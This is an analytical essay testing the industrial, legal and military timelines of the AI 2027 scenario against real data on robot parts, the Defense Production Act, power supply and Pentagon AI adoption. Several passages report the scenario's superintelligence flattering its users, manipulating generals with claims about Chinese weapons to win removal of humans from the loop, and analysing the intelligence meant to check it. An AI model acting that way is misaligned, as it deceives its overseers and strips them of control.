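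He finds that output would double about once a year, or in well under two years once he allows for construction delays. Making the robots and chips ten times as expensive barely changes the doubling time, because they are a small fraction of total output. He assumes only AGI, with no superintelligence and no new technology. This analysis supports a doubling time of about a year much better than the weight of a car plant does.

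It applies to an economy that is already fully automated, though, and building one takes time. In Binder's model of the transition, total output takes several years to double for the first time. Electricity generation needs so much equipment that it takes about four years to double, then another two to double again. Robot output goes from near zero to tens of millions within a few years. A million a month would fit easily into that forecast, but not necessarily in the first year.

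Copying can't produce the first million a month in *AI 2027* either. Growing twentyfold takes a little over four doublings, or more than four years at one doubling a year. The first million has to come from taking over plants, parts and workers from the existing economy. Kokotajlo and Lifland accept this, and write that trade with the human economy would have a huge effect early on. The 2028 date therefore depends on how quickly factories can convert, and the doubling time matters only after that.

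### Weapons now or factories first

Reinvestment also delays the weapons. Suppose the zones make a million robots a month and could double their output in a year by reinvesting everything. If they reinvest for the first year and make only weapons in the second, they have 24 million weapons after two years, the same number as if they had made weapons from the start. After three years, they have 48 million instead of 36 million.

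A government should build weapons immediately if it expects a war within a year or so, and factories if it expects one in 2032. The governments in *AI 2027* put most of their industrial capacity into expanding that capacity, while telling each other and themselves that the threat is urgent. That seems a strange choice for military leaders who fear a war, although it may suit the AIs advising them. If real governments were more impatient, they would have more weapons in 2029 and a smaller robot economy in 2030 than in the scenario.

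### The industrial explosion

Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, has the most developed case for fast growth. *The industrial explosion* describes three stages:

1. AI directs human workers, which could raise physical output tenfold within a few years.
2. Robots replace the workers, and with current physical technology the factories, robots and other equipment could copy themselves about once a year.
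3. Nanotechnology lets tiny machines build almost any structure that physics allows.

*AI 2027* depends on the first stage happening in 2028. A tenfold rise over three years would mean doubling about every 11 months. That is very fast for an economy, but *AI 2027* has production of one product grow twentyfold in six months. Both are possible, because a country can expand one industry much faster than its whole economy by diverting resources from the others, as America did with aircraft. But because the two rates are so different, the first stage gives little direct support for the scenario's date.

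The later stages become faster partly because manufacturers learn from experience. The cost of a product tends to fall by a steady percentage each time total production doubles, a pattern known as Wright's law. If a superintelligence learned ten times as much from each robot, it could reach a given growth rate after building a tenth as many. But that would be a one-off gain, and growth would then follow the usual pattern. In Forethought's *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Tom Davidson and Will MacAskill discuss the case for doubling times as short as a week, along with the limits natural resources might impose. Forecasts that superhuman AI will decide wars before 2030 should not depend on factories doubling every week.

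The usual objection is that something will run short, and Binder has good answers to several versions of it. Mining is only about 1% of output, so even a large rise in its costs would do little to slow growth. Cheap oil would run out after the economy had grown severalfold, but an economy running on solar panels, batteries and nuclear power would still double in closer to two years than one. If robots can't do one task in 20, people who used to do the other 19 can move to that one, and production can grow twentyfold before it needs more workers.

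That last answer is a little too simple. A lawyer who has lost her job can't immediately repair a gear-grinding machine, and only a few hundred people might know how to do the missing task. Retraining with a superintelligent tutor would help. Still, these replies show that shortages probably wouldn't stop the growth. They are less useful for choosing between 2028 and 2031. A two-year shortage hardly matters to Binder, who says that nobody knows whether AGI will come in 2030 or 2050, but it matters a great deal to a forecast of who would win a war in 2029.

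The number of factories each country starts with also matters. Binder points out that in an economy that doubles every year, a two-year head start means four times the production. But China installed about nine times as many industrial robots as the United States in 2025. On that crude measure, an American economy that grew fourfold before China's began to grow would still be less than half the size of China's. Forethought similarly raises the possibility that an authoritarian country could lose the race to AGI and still win the industrial one. Permits, electricity connections and emergency powers would affect how quickly either country could start.

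### The gears in a robot's joints

Reducers are the humanoid part most likely to run short. Electric motors spin fast but produce little turning force. A reducer is a set of precise gears that trades speed for force, so a small motor can lift a heavy leg. Each humanoid has 20 to 40 reducers, including planetary reducers in the thighs. Denain and Rivière estimate that the world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year and that each humanoid needs six. That is enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else buys any.

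Building 12 million humanoids a year would take 72 million planetary reducers, 24 times the current annual supply. Denain and Rivière expect reducer output to at least double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 without a shock. They think a shock could increase output 10 to 30 times, enough for 5 to 15 million humanoids a year. Reducers don't need the clean rooms that chips do, and Chinese manufacturers are already investing heavily.

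Other parts would run out later. Current supplies of torque sensors and precise position sensors would each be enough for about 1.25 million humanoids a year, and the supply of servo motors would be enough for about 4.5 million. Cameras, bearings and batteries aren't a problem. A superintelligence might also design robots that need fewer gears, perhaps with simple grippers in place of hands. Tesla has instead put about 50 motors and other moving parts in each hand of its Optimus robot. If most companies copied Tesla, the demand for reducers per robot could triple.

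Denain and Rivière put these limits together in an example that happens to begin when superintelligence arrives in *AI 2027*'s race ending. Demand for robots jumps at the end of 2027, with ordinary people running the factories. Much of 2028 goes on building capacity. By the end of 2030, they think the world could be making robots at these yearly rates:

| Kind of robot | Clearly achievable | Plausible with more luck or effort |
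|---|---|---|
| Humanoids | 1.5–3 million | 5–10 million |
| Quadrupeds | 2–5 million | 8–15 million |
| Drones | 100–200 million | 300–500 million |

The plausible ranges for the two kinds of legged robot add up to 13 to 25 million a year, or more than a million a month. So if robots suddenly became useful enough for everyone to want one, human managers might reach *AI 2027*'s figure by the end of 2030, two years later than its superintelligences do. The clearly achievable ranges add up to only 3.5 to 8 million a year.

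This estimate is the best reason to take the robot forecast seriously. If people could do it in three years, it isn't outlandish to think a superintelligence could do it in one or two. However, the estimate covers the whole world, and most of that growth would probably be in China.

### Drones first, submarines last

A single date for robots hides very large differences between weapons.

Cheap drones could come first, perhaps even before superintelligence. They use parts that the electronics industry makes by the million, and workers can assemble them on a bench. Ukraine, a poor country under bombardment, made about 2 million drones in 2024, and its defence ministry planned to buy about 4.5 million small piloted ones in 2025, about 375,000 a month. Denain and Rivière think propellers, and possibly chips, would eventually limit drone production, but propellers are much easier to make than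 reducers. A million a month within a year is a cautious forecast for the swarms of small kamikaze drones that *AI 2027* describes.

Missiles and interceptors are much slower to produce. They need rocket motors, explosives and seekers (the sensors that guide them to a target), which only a few companies make. Lockheed Martin built about 600 of its newest Patriot interceptors in 2025, and in January 2026 it agreed with the Pentagon to raise production to 2,000 a year over seven years. At five times that pace, the increase would take about 17 months. But Patriots stop shorter-range missiles. Defending against a single Chinese silo field might require about 70,000 orbital interceptors, which a factory making 2,000 a year would need 35 years to build. The missile shields in these scenarios therefore need an industry that doesn't exist yet, as well as rockets to launch the interceptors.

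Nuclear submarines would come last. American shipyards have recently delivered a little over one attack submarine a year, against a goal of two, despite billions of dollars of extra funding. Each takes seven years or more to build. Car plants can't help make reactors or hulls that withstand great pressure, and experienced welders are scarce. Even if built five times as fast, a submarine started in mid-2028 wouldn't be ready until the end of 2029.

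The few thousand undersea drones on *AI 2027*'s list are somewhere in the middle. That is a small number for a converted car plant, and the drones could share batteries and motors with other robots. But they would also need pressure hulls, good sonar and enough power to follow a submarine for weeks, and no company makes such a machine in quantity. The first thousand seem possible within a year or two of superintelligence if the design works.

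So the factories could give a country an overwhelming number of small drones years before they gave it the means to disarm a nuclear power. Armed forces would still have to test and accept whatever the factories made.

### What the first AI-run factories would show

Factory conversions run by AI could test the guess of five times wartime speed before superintelligence arrives. Companies already use AI to plan production, and some will let it direct a whole conversion. The most useful measure would be the time from a plant's last car to its full rate of robot production, which could be compared with the eight to ten months that Ford's conversion at Louisville took. If AI-run conversions in 2027 and 2028 took about two months, the race ending's schedule would look reasonable. If they took six, the speed-up over current practice would be only about one and a half times. With the same speed-up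 applied to the wartime fighter ramp, production would reach a million complicated robots a month in mid-2030, even if the zones opened in mid-2028.

World output of reducers would be just as informative, because a robot company can supply one showcase factory by buying up gears that other manufacturers need. If world output more than doubled in a year, the parts industry would be keeping up. Labour would be worth tracking too, because factories can't copy themselves while they still need thousands of people to install machines. Binder's yearly doubling starts to apply only when the hours of human work per robot, including work at suppliers and power stations, fall close to zero.

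## How fast governments could mobilise industry

The robot factories in *AI 2027* get land, money and workers within months because two governments waive the usual rules for them. The scenario has governments intervene in industry several times before that, and Aschenbrenner expects interventions of his own:

| Date | State action | Scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | China creates a development zone at the Tianwan nuclear plant | *AI 2027* |
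| Late 2026 | Pentagon contract with OpenBrain, with a top priority rating | *AI 2027* |
| August 2027 | Plan to take rival companies' datacentres under emergency law | *AI 2027* |
| 2027 or 2028 | Government AGI project begins | *Situational Awareness* |
| 2028 | Special economic zones in both countries | *AI 2027* |
| About 2030 | A single AI cluster that uses a fifth of American electricity | *Situational Awareness* |

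The Pentagon contract was an easy forecast, since OpenAI signed one worth up to $200 million in June 2025. Supplying the electricity is a far bigger commitment. Aschenbrenner thinks the largest cluster of 2030 could draw 100 gigawatts (GW), and that gas from the shale fields around Pennsylvania could power it. He estimates that this would take about 1,200 new wells. Forty rigs each drilling three wells a month would finish them in ten months. He wants the federal government to relax environmental review and open federal land.

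### What a president can order within weeks

The main American tool for mobilising industry is the Defense Production Act (DPA) of 1950. Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026) describes the three parts still in force. Title I lets the president put defence orders ahead of other orders. Title III lets him use loans, purchases and subsidies to expand production. Title VII covers voluntary agreements with industry, among other things.

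Kokotajlo and Lifland give OpenBrain's contract a DX rating, the higher of the two priority levels under Title I. A supplier has to fill DX orders first, then orders with the lower DO rating, then unrated orders. The Pentagon can issue a rating quickly, but a rating only changes which orders a supplier fills first.

Suppose a factory makes 100 large transformers a year and has 250 on order, so a new customer waits two and a half years. A DX order for 50 goes to the front, so the government gets its transformers in six months and everyone else waits six months longer. An order for 500 would take five years even with a DX rating. The Navy's Columbia-class missile submarine has a DX rating, but the first one is running at least a year late.

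In *AI 2027*, the White House's August 2027 plan to take datacentres relies on the Defense Production Act (DPA) and would raise OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20% to 50%. But the DPA's power to requisition property lapsed after 1953, as Taxpayers for Common Sense notes. The Supreme Court also ruled against President Truman eight weeks after he seized the country's steel mills in April 1952 to prevent a strike during the Korean War.

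Kokotajlo and Lifland acknowledge that the plan would be "a huge political and legal nightmare" if the companies' bosses resisted. In the slowdown ending, the bosses instead accept token payments and don't sue, and in return they get places in the merged company. A government could also try ordering the companies to give defence projects priority when selling computing time. This would be a new use of Title I, but it wouldn't require seizing anything.

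*AI 2027* assumes that Congress and the courts will be too slow, too divided or too deferential to stop the President. The steel case suggests otherwise, but a more recent case partly supports the assumption. In February 2026 the Supreme Court struck down tariffs that President Trump had imposed under an emergency law, but only after he had collected them for about a year, which is a long time in the scenario.

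The Trump administration has also been willing to stretch the DPA. In February 2026 defence officials threatened to use it to get wider access to Anthropic's models. The lawyer Joel Dodge told AP that nobody had ever used the law to force a company to supply a product it considered unsafe (*What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*, 2026). In November the Washington Post reported that Pentagon leaders had considered using the DPA to press Nvidia's board to rehire its chief executive (cited in The Jerusalem Post, *Pete Hegseth, officials weighed using emergency law to reinstate Nvidia's Huang*). The Pentagon denied it. The law doesn't let a president choose a company's boss, but an official said it could force Nvidia to shift production to less profitable military work. Threats like these may get results faster than a court case would.

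### Where Congress and the states come in

Threats are less effective for getting money. Under Title III of the Defense Production Act, the government needs an act of Congress to spend a total of more than $50 million on purchases and subsidies for one shortfall. The president can waive many of the law's conditions in a national emergency, but he still needs money that Congress has appropriated. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) describes how the administration has been spending a $1 billion fund from 2025. One grant of up to $50 million supports a two-year project to add 290 megawatts of transmission capacity in Virginia and West Virginia. Aschenbrenner's cluster would need about 345 times as much power.

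Federal environmental review is easier to shorten. Trump declared an energy emergency on his first day back in office in January 2025, and that April the Interior Department announced that it would complete reviews of many energy and mining projects in 14 to 28 days. It approved a uranium mine in Utah after 11 days. Full environmental impact statements had typically taken more than two years. But a fast review can leave gaps that opponents can challenge in court, and it doesn't replace state air and water permits.

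Building on federal land avoids buying private land and most local zoning. In July 2025 Trump ordered agencies to make federal land available for datacentres, and the Energy Department chose four of its own sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the Manhattan Project enriched uranium. Such sites already have guards and roads, but a large factory there may still need new power lines across other people's land.

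| Tool | What it can't do | How soon | Who else has to agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority rating | Create new capacity | Days to weeks | Nobody |
| DPA loans and purchases | Spend money Congress hasn't provided | Weeks to decide, often years to build | Congress, for large sums |
| Other transaction agreement | Compel a company | Weeks to months | The company |
| Emergency environmental review | Replace state permits or prevent lawsuits | Weeks | Nobody at first, then perhaps a court |
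| Federal land | Provide power and water | Months | Often the state and the utility |
| Special economic zone | Work without power, machines and staff | Months in a crisis, otherwise years | Congress and usually the state |

A special economic zone like the ones in *AI 2027* would go well beyond the president's existing powers, because it would suspend many federal and state laws at once. Congress granted a similar power in 2005, when it let the Secretary of Homeland Security waive any legal requirement that would slow construction of barriers on the Mexican border. The law also restricts lawsuits to constitutional claims. Even with that power, Trump's first administration built only about 450 miles of barrier in four years, mostly to replace older ones, and it still had to buy land from Texans who didn't want to sell.

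### Four mobilisations with dates

The 1942 halt to car production is the best evidence that a government can mobilise industry quickly. President Roosevelt created the War Production Board on 16 January, and car companies had stopped building civilian cars by about 10 February, nine weeks after Pearl Harbor. In March, Congress strengthened the government's control over materials and its power to take property.

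But France had fallen in June 1940, and American companies still made more than 3.5 million cars in 1941. Measured from when the danger became obvious, the halt in car production took 20 months. The early controls also worked badly. Officials issued more top priority ratings than there was metal to fill them, so a high rating came to mean very little. In November 1942 the board announced a new system that gave each programme a fixed share of the steel, copper and aluminium, but this took full effect only in July 1943. A superintelligence could probably have worked out those shares in an afternoon, but it would have had more trouble increasing the supply of copper.

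Operation Warp Speed, the American programme for Covid-19 vaccines, began on 15 May 2020, and regulators authorised the first vaccine on 11 December. The government paid companies to start manufacturing before the trials had finished, so that doses would be ready if the trials succeeded. It also gave vaccine makers priority ratings, which led to a shortage of at least one other drug. Tepezza, which treats an eye disease, ran short for several months because the factory that filled its vials had to fill vaccine orders first.

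Moderna's vaccine shows that designing a product quickly can do little to shorten the whole job. Scientists settled the design by 13 January 2020, a few days after the virus's genome became public, but testing the vaccine and getting it authorised took another eleven months. Although Operation Warp Speed, the US vaccine programme, was a great success, manufacturers had released about 64 million doses by the end of January 2021, against an original target of 300 million.

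The CHIPS Act, which subsidises American chip factories, shows the normal pace. President Biden signed it in August 2022, and the Commerce Department finalised its first award to a leading chipmaker, TSMC, 27 months later. Congress didn't exempt many of the projects from federal environmental review until October 2024, and Micron broke ground on its New York site only in January 2026. TSMC's first Arizona plant started volume production in late 2024, but TSMC had begun building it in 2021, before the law existed. A less advanced TSMC plant in Japan took about two years and eight months from the start of construction to volume production, roughly a year less than the one in Arizona. A fair guess is that a better-organised country could save about that year on this kind of factory, but cutting the remaining time would be harder.

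Shenzhen is the obvious precedent for *AI 2027*'s zones. China's leaders began discussing export zones in spring 1979 and passed the law in August 1980. Official figures, not adjusted for inflation, show the city's economy growing about twentyfold between 1979 and 1985. This fits *AI 2027*'s claim that a zone can grow very fast by trading with the economy around it, because Shenzhen drew on money and managers from Hong Kong and workers from all over China. But Shenzhen started from almost nothing, and its twentyfold growth took six years, while *AI 2027* gives its zones about half a year to go from opening to producing a million new robots a month.

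### Waiting for electricity

AI companies have already been trying to build as fast as they can, with plenty of money and a supportive president, but getting electricity still slows them down. American power plants that started running in 2023 had typically asked to connect to the grid about five years earlier. By 2025 a large transformer took around two and a half years to arrive, and many buyers of big gas turbines expected to wait until 2029 or later. In August 2026 Texas, which had attracted developers partly because it connected them quickly, paused datacentre connections.

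Some of this wait is for grid operators to study whether each new project will overload the network, and AI could probably do those studies much faster. The federal government could also move important projects up the queue. A presidential finding already names transformers and transmission lines as essential to national defence, according to Roll Call, so they qualify for DPA support.

The turbines are a harder limit. GE Vernova, one of the world's largest makers, plans to reach about 24 GW a year by 2028. Aschenbrenner's 100 GW would take all of that output for a little over four years, so the wells could be ready more than three years before the last power plant. Other manufacturers, smaller engines, solar panels and batteries could make up part of the difference. Elon Musk's xAI worked around this limit by running dozens of mobile gas turbines beside its Memphis datacentre, some before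 it had air permits.

Congress may remove some of the legal delay. Legal 500's *Beyond The Midterms* (2026) describes a bipartisan Senate bill from September 2026 that would penalise agencies for missing a two-year deadline on full environmental reviews, give opponents 150 days to sue, and widen federal authority over interstate power lines. The bill had not passed by the end of October. A two-year deadline would be real progress for an ordinary power line, but the race ending of *AI 2027* goes from superintelligence to a world overrun with robots in the same amount of time.

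The first robot factories could avoid much of this because, in *AI 2027*, they are converted car plants, which already have grid connections, water, road access and most of their permits. Two dozen plants using 200 MW each would need about 5 GW in total, much of which they would already have. OpenBrain can also buy the plants, so nobody has to seize them. Permits and power are therefore a weak reason to doubt the first million robots a month, but a much stronger reason to doubt the next stage, when the zones are supposed to double in size about once a year on new land.

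### What China can order

China would probably find the construction easier. In 2024 it added more than 400 GW of generating capacity, mostly solar and wind, while the United States added about 50 GW. China's central government controls the main grid companies and the largest banks, and city governments control the supply of land. Courts are also unlikely to stop a project that national leaders want.

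However, a government can order buildings without getting a working industry. China announced a new city, Xiong'an, in 2017 and has spent over $100 billion on it, but residents and companies have been slow to come. A chip company in Wuhan, HSMC, raised billions of dollars with local government support and collapsed in 2020 without making any chips. Similarly, in *AI 2027*, the Tianwan zone has enough power for the world's largest centralised cluster in mid-2026, but China is at least a year from having the chips to use that power.

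Superintelligence might reduce this weakness by supplying the expertise that HSMC lacked. If both countries had comparable AI, China would have the advantage in most of the remaining work, such as pouring concrete and connecting power lines. This is another reason to doubt that an American lead of a few months in AI would become a lead in weapons.

### Would anyone mobilise before a crisis?

In late 2026 the American government did not act as if it expected to need the country's factories soon. On 29 September Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls and outside auditors. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, whereas a government about to take charge of the industry would probably have asked for more.

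Congress was funding the government through a stopgap law until 11 December. The Pentagon can't use this money to start new programmes, sign multiyear contracts or raise production rates, apart from listed exceptions (Senate Appropriations Committee, *Division A*). The DPA expires on the same day unless Congress extends it (American Subcontractors Association, *Congress Advances Stopgap Funding Bill Through December 11*). It has lapsed before, including for most of the Gulf crisis of 1990–91 and in autumn 2025. During a lapse, agencies can't issue new contracts with priority ratings (Haynes Boone, *Defense Production Act Lapse Effects on Rated Contracts and Orders*).

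Mobilisation could be slow even in wartime. In June 2026, during the war with Iran, Trump used the DPA to let munitions companies plan production together, a step that had taken nine months to prepare, according to Defense Daily's *Trump Leverages Defense Production Act To Boost Munitions Collaboration Within Industry*. By then the US might have used more than half its stock of four important munitions, according to an estimate in CBS News' *Trump invokes Defense Production Act to boost weapons manufacturing*. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had testified that replacing what the US had fired could take "months to years".

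Trump has shown that a president can declare an emergency in peacetime whenever he likes, so a House bill that would limit Title I to declared emergencies and disasters would barely delay a determined president. Making voters and companies give something up is harder, and Roosevelt managed to halt civilian car production only after Japan had attacked.

The visible crisis in *AI 2027* is about AI itself, which makes it a poor basis for creating special economic zones run by AI. In October 2027 a newspaper reveals that OpenBrain's AI may be out of control. Congress sends subpoenas, many legislators want to stop AI, and 20% of Americans call it the country's most important problem. About nine months later, in the race ending, the US lets an AI run its new industrial zones. The scenario attributes this to Agent-5's skill as a lobbyist, a booming economy, generous payments to people who lose their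 jobs, and fear of China. That could happen, but public alarm about AI could just as easily lead Congress to refuse the waivers for the zones.

### Which delays would be left

| Delay | Can a determined government remove it? | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing rules | Yes, within weeks | Finding the money |
| Federal environmental review | Mostly, within weeks | Lawsuits |
| State and local permits | With a new federal law or the state's consent | Local resistance |
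| Place in the queue for equipment | Yes, for some projects | Longer waits for everyone else |
| Total supply of transformers and turbines | No, though it can pay for new factories | One to several years |
| Building, installing and starting up machines | No, though AI and extra shifts would help | Months to years |

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, officials want the zones in early 2028. If Congress acted within 16 weeks, as it did when it granted new powers after Pearl Harbor, the zones could open by mid-2028 and the scenario's date would hold. If the waivers took 26 months, as the environmental exemption for chip factories did, the zones would open in spring 2030. Converted car plants could start making robots in the meantime.

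A superintelligence might design equipment that needs fewer of the scarce parts, and it would complete the paperwork faster. But a new factory that ordered an ordinary large transformer in early 2028, without a priority rating, would not receive it until mid-2030.

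## How fast armed forces could adopt superhuman AI

In *AI 2027*, the American armed forces adopt AI slowly at first, then quickly. Procurement rules hold the Pentagon back in late 2026. In August 2027, four months before superintelligence, it still hasn't put the latest models into its command networks and has only tried older ones for data analysis and surveillance. Less than a year later, by mid-2028, its commanders are taking humans out of the loop and letting a superintelligence run much of the fighting.

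Aschenbrenner also expects the government to rebuild its forces around superintelligence, but he doesn't estimate how long that would take.

### What changes the commanders' minds

In *AI 2027*, OpenBrain's managers are the first to learn to trust AI's advice. In June 2027 they are reluctant to defer to Agent-3, but they gradually start to because it does well on short-term decisions. It helps less when results are hard to judge, because it tends to tell people what they want to hear. In December, military leaders get direct access to Agent-5. Almost everyone with access talks to it for hours a day, and people who refuse lose out to rivals who use it.

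Once Agent-5 has persuaded the generals that China is building terrifying weapons, they see taking humans out of the loop as less dangerous than falling behind. Kokotajlo and Lifland think the story would still work if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist.

Growing trust in Agent-5 is believable for everyday work, but it is a weak basis for letting it run a war. A general can check within days whether Agent-5 predicted a supply shortage correctly, but even a long record of good budget advice doesn't show how well it would fight China, which nobody can check until the war starts.

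Fear has more historical precedent as a reason for fast adoption, since frightened governments have dropped their usual rules before. But in the scenario, the fear depends on what Agent-5 tells the generals about Chinese weapons. The generals would normally check such claims against intelligence from spies and satellites. They lose that check if Agent-5 also analyses the intelligence, which is one of the jobs the scenario suggests for it. The rush to adopt AI in 2028 therefore depends partly on how much work the armed forces have already handed over to AI.

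American law would do little to stop the US armed forces from adopting superhuman AI quickly, and commanders' reluctance is the bigger obstacle. Pentagon policy requires senior officials to review most new autonomous weapons before development and again before use, but the defence secretary can rewrite the policy, and his deputy can waive the reviews in an emergency.

### How the contracting forecast turned out

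*AI 2027* was right that the Pentagon would contract directly with the leading AI companies, but this happened sooner than forecast. OpenAI signed its deal in June 2025, two months after the scenario was published. The deal was an Other Transaction agreement, a detail Kokotajlo and Lifland had little confidence in. Anthropic signed a $200 million contract the next month and was the first company to put a frontier model on classified government networks, according to The Cipher Brief.

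The scenario includes nothing like the dispute that followed between Anthropic and the Pentagon. Anthropic refused to waive its restrictions on autonomous weapons and mass domestic surveillance, and talks broke down. The Pentagon then declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label it had never before applied to an American company, and Anthropic sued.

Disputes like this can delay adoption even when the technology works and the money is available. The Pentagon can turn to other suppliers, but if the company that refuses has the best model, the armed forces have to use the second best. If the country's whole lead is only a few months, using the second-best model could erase most of it.

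### Two million users and a long wait for Grok

In January 2026, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth issued an AI strategy to speed up adoption at the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) summarises his three memoranda, which include seven "Pace-Setting Projects", each with one accountable leader and a tight schedule. Hegseth also gave his AI office 30 days to define measures of deployment speed and told it to report on them at least monthly, according to an official account published by Air University.

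The number of people using AI at the Pentagon has since grown very fast, from about 80,000 to 1.5 million in the year to May (Smith (2026), in *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates*). GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's portal for commercial chatbots, had almost 1.7 million users by July (Kelley (2026), in *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions*). In September, more than two million people used it in a single week (Graham (2026), in *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week*), roughly two-thirds of the Pentagon's soldiers, civilians and contractors.

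These figures show that a huge organisation can start using new software within months, but not that it fights any better, because a clerk who drafts one memo counts as a user. The Pentagon's AI office has also set up a task force to speed up adoption (Collins, 2026, *All About GenAI.mil Task Force, the Team Accelerating Pentagon’s AI Transformation*). The task force is streamlining the workflows of units such as the 82nd Airborne Division, which is probably a better sign of real adoption than the number of users.

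Getting a new model onto the network has been slower than getting people to use it. In January Hegseth announced plans to put xAI's model Grok on the Pentagon's classified and unclassified networks. Grok and ChatGPT joined GenAI.mil about seven and a half months later, on 31 August (Vincent 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*). The strategy's goal was to have new models in use within 30 days of public release.

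In most of the 2026 comparisons, the American lead over China is about seven and a half months. If the US armed forces always used models that were seven and a half months old, their AI would be about as good as what Chinese companies already had. China's army presumably has delays too. But Aaron Estes, a former defence official, told The Cipher Brief that a three-month gap between models can disappear quickly if the side with the older models is better at putting them to use.

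*AI 2027* allows much less time. OpenBrain deploys Agent-5 internally in November 2027, and by December copies of it are handling secret information in specially protected datacentres. This speed is partly justified, because government officials have worked inside the project for months and its staff already have security clearances. But the scenario also has those clearances granted in about two months, when a top-secret one ordinarily takes more than half a year.

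### Maven and the harder kinds of software

Project Maven shows how long armed forces can take to adopt software that soldiers rely on to find targets. The Pentagon started it in 2017 to recognise objects in drone video. It grew into the Maven Smart System, which the Pentagon's AI office (CDAO) describes as a platform for combining sensor data and detecting objects in real time. By 2025 more than 20,000 people were using it, and NATO had bought a version.

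Researchers at Georgetown University found that about 20 soldiers using Maven could do the targeting work that had taken some 2,000 people during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. But Maven had taken eight years to spread that far, while GenAI.mil took a few months. Maven was slower because it needed data from many sensors and a corps willing to rebuild its exercises around it, whereas a chatbot needs only a user and a browser.

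The Pentagon now wants AI agents to do more in battle management. *Pentagon Launches 'Agent Network' to Advance AI-Enabled Battle Management* (Edwards, 2026) describes a system that scans intelligence continuously and gives commanders options within seconds. People still make the targeting decisions. The Pentagon launched it in June, less than six months after the strategy, but it still had to go through rigorous testing and operational evaluation.

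Many of these systems also stop working when they lose their network connection, which an enemy would try to cut at the start of a war. The Cipher Brief reports that the Pentagon can reach OpenAI's models only through the cloud, so it can't build them into weapons or equipment that troops carry. The US Army began a project in March to make AI that works without a connection. A superintelligence might design a model small enough to run on a chip inside a drone, but someone would still have to install the chip.

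### Eleven years for a new weapon

New weapons take far longer to field than software. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the Pentagon for Congress, measures how long major programmes take from their start until the first units can operate and maintain the weapon. Its *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) reports that the average has risen to just over 12 years. The 43 programmes that had reached that point took an average of 11 years, and 17 that hadn't yet reached it were expected to average about 12.4 years.

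In *AI 2027*'s race ending, superintelligence arrives in December 2027. A weapon programme that started then and took 11 years would deliver its first weapons to troops in December 2038. The Pentagon has a faster route meant to take five years, which would move the date up to the end of 2032. But 18 of the 40 programmes that took this route between 2018 and 2025 began with several immature technologies, and some have ended without producing anything troops could use.

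A superintelligence could help a lot with immature technology, since making it work is partly a research problem. Suppose that 60% of the usual 132 months goes on design, paperwork and waiting for decisions, and 40% on building and physical testing. If AI made that 60% ten times faster but couldn't speed up building and testing, the programme would take about 61 months. If it also halved building and testing time, the programme would take about 34 months. The 60/40 split is only illustrative, but it shows why even very fast design would leave years of building and testing.

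These programmes are unusually large, so they may be a poor guide to small drones. The Pentagon's Replicator programme is a better one. In August 2023 the Pentagon promised to field several thousand cheap autonomous systems within two years. By the deadline it had fielded only hundreds, according to a former official cited in the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Replicator Initiative* (2026). Even 900 over two years would have averaged fewer than 40 a month, when Ukraine was using perhaps 10,000 cheap drones a month.

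Replicator's defenders reasonably say it did more than deliver drones. MeriTalk reports that the programme put thousands more on contract, and The Washington Times (2025) describes claims that it changed how the Pentagon buys such systems. But several of the systems it chose, including the Switchblade 600 attack drone, were existing products, so faster design wouldn't have helped much with them. The programme needed money, production capacity, and military units ready to receive the drones.

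Soldiers can also reject the technology they are given. The US Army spent eight years on an augmented-reality headset that made some testers feel sick. GAO's *Beyond Business as Usual* (2026) uses the program as an example of waste, with nearly 10,000 headsets going into storage.

### What Ukraine does in weeks

In Ukraine, drone makers often counter a new jamming method in a few weeks to three months. Pilots send complaints straight to the manufacturers, who change a radio frequency or some software and send the drones back. Units can also order many drones themselves from an online market, which removes several steps that slowed Replicator.

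Changes to the hardware take longer. In 2024 Russia began using drones controlled through a long fibre-optic cable, so jamming doesn't affect them. Ukraine needed about a year to field its own in large numbers. Reorganising the armed forces took longer still. Ukraine created a separate branch for drones in 2024, two years after the full-scale invasion, even though drones had been important from the start.

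Ukraine adapts its drones quickly partly because its designers learn about Russian jamming every day from failed attacks. An American superintelligence preparing for war with China could redesign a drone every week, but it would have to guess which Chinese countermeasures the drone would face. Simulation can't fully replace combat experience, so some of the peacetime delay would remain even without any bureaucracy.

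Other countries would also struggle to copy Ukraine's methods. On ChinaTalk, Joshi points out that Ukrainian drones still contain many Chinese parts, which American law bars from the Pentagon's drones. Western governments set standards for cybersecurity and resistance to jamming that many Ukrainian drones wouldn't meet. A government at war might relax those rules, but it would still need to find the parts elsewhere.

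### What better AI could speed up

Adoption includes several kinds of work, and AI would help with some much more than others:

| Part of adoption | What AI could do faster | What would still take time |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Write and compare bids | Getting the money, agreeing on permitted uses |
| Classified networks | Check code, prepare security documents | Clearances, secure datacentres, official approval |
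| Testing | Run millions of simulations | Live trials |
| Training | Tutor each soldier, simplify the controls | Units practising together |
| Doctrine | Write drafts, run war games | Getting officers to agree and change their units |
| Replacing equipment | Design the replacement | Building it, delivering it, retiring the old equipment |

The Pentagon is already trying to use AI to speed up decisions about which information to classify, in an October project that Lawrence (2026) describes in *Pentagon launches pilot program that will use AI to manage sensitive information*. If the project works, AI could get access to useful data sooner, though an official still has to take responsibility for a leak.

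Live testing is harder to shorten. Establishing an error rate below one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 flawless tests, as it would for a disarming strike, or 150 days at 20 live trials a day. Testers should start again with each new version of the AI, because it could behave differently. AI companies release new models every few months, so the armed forces must either rely mostly on simulation or keep using old models. In *AI 2027*, the generals effectively choose to trust the new model.

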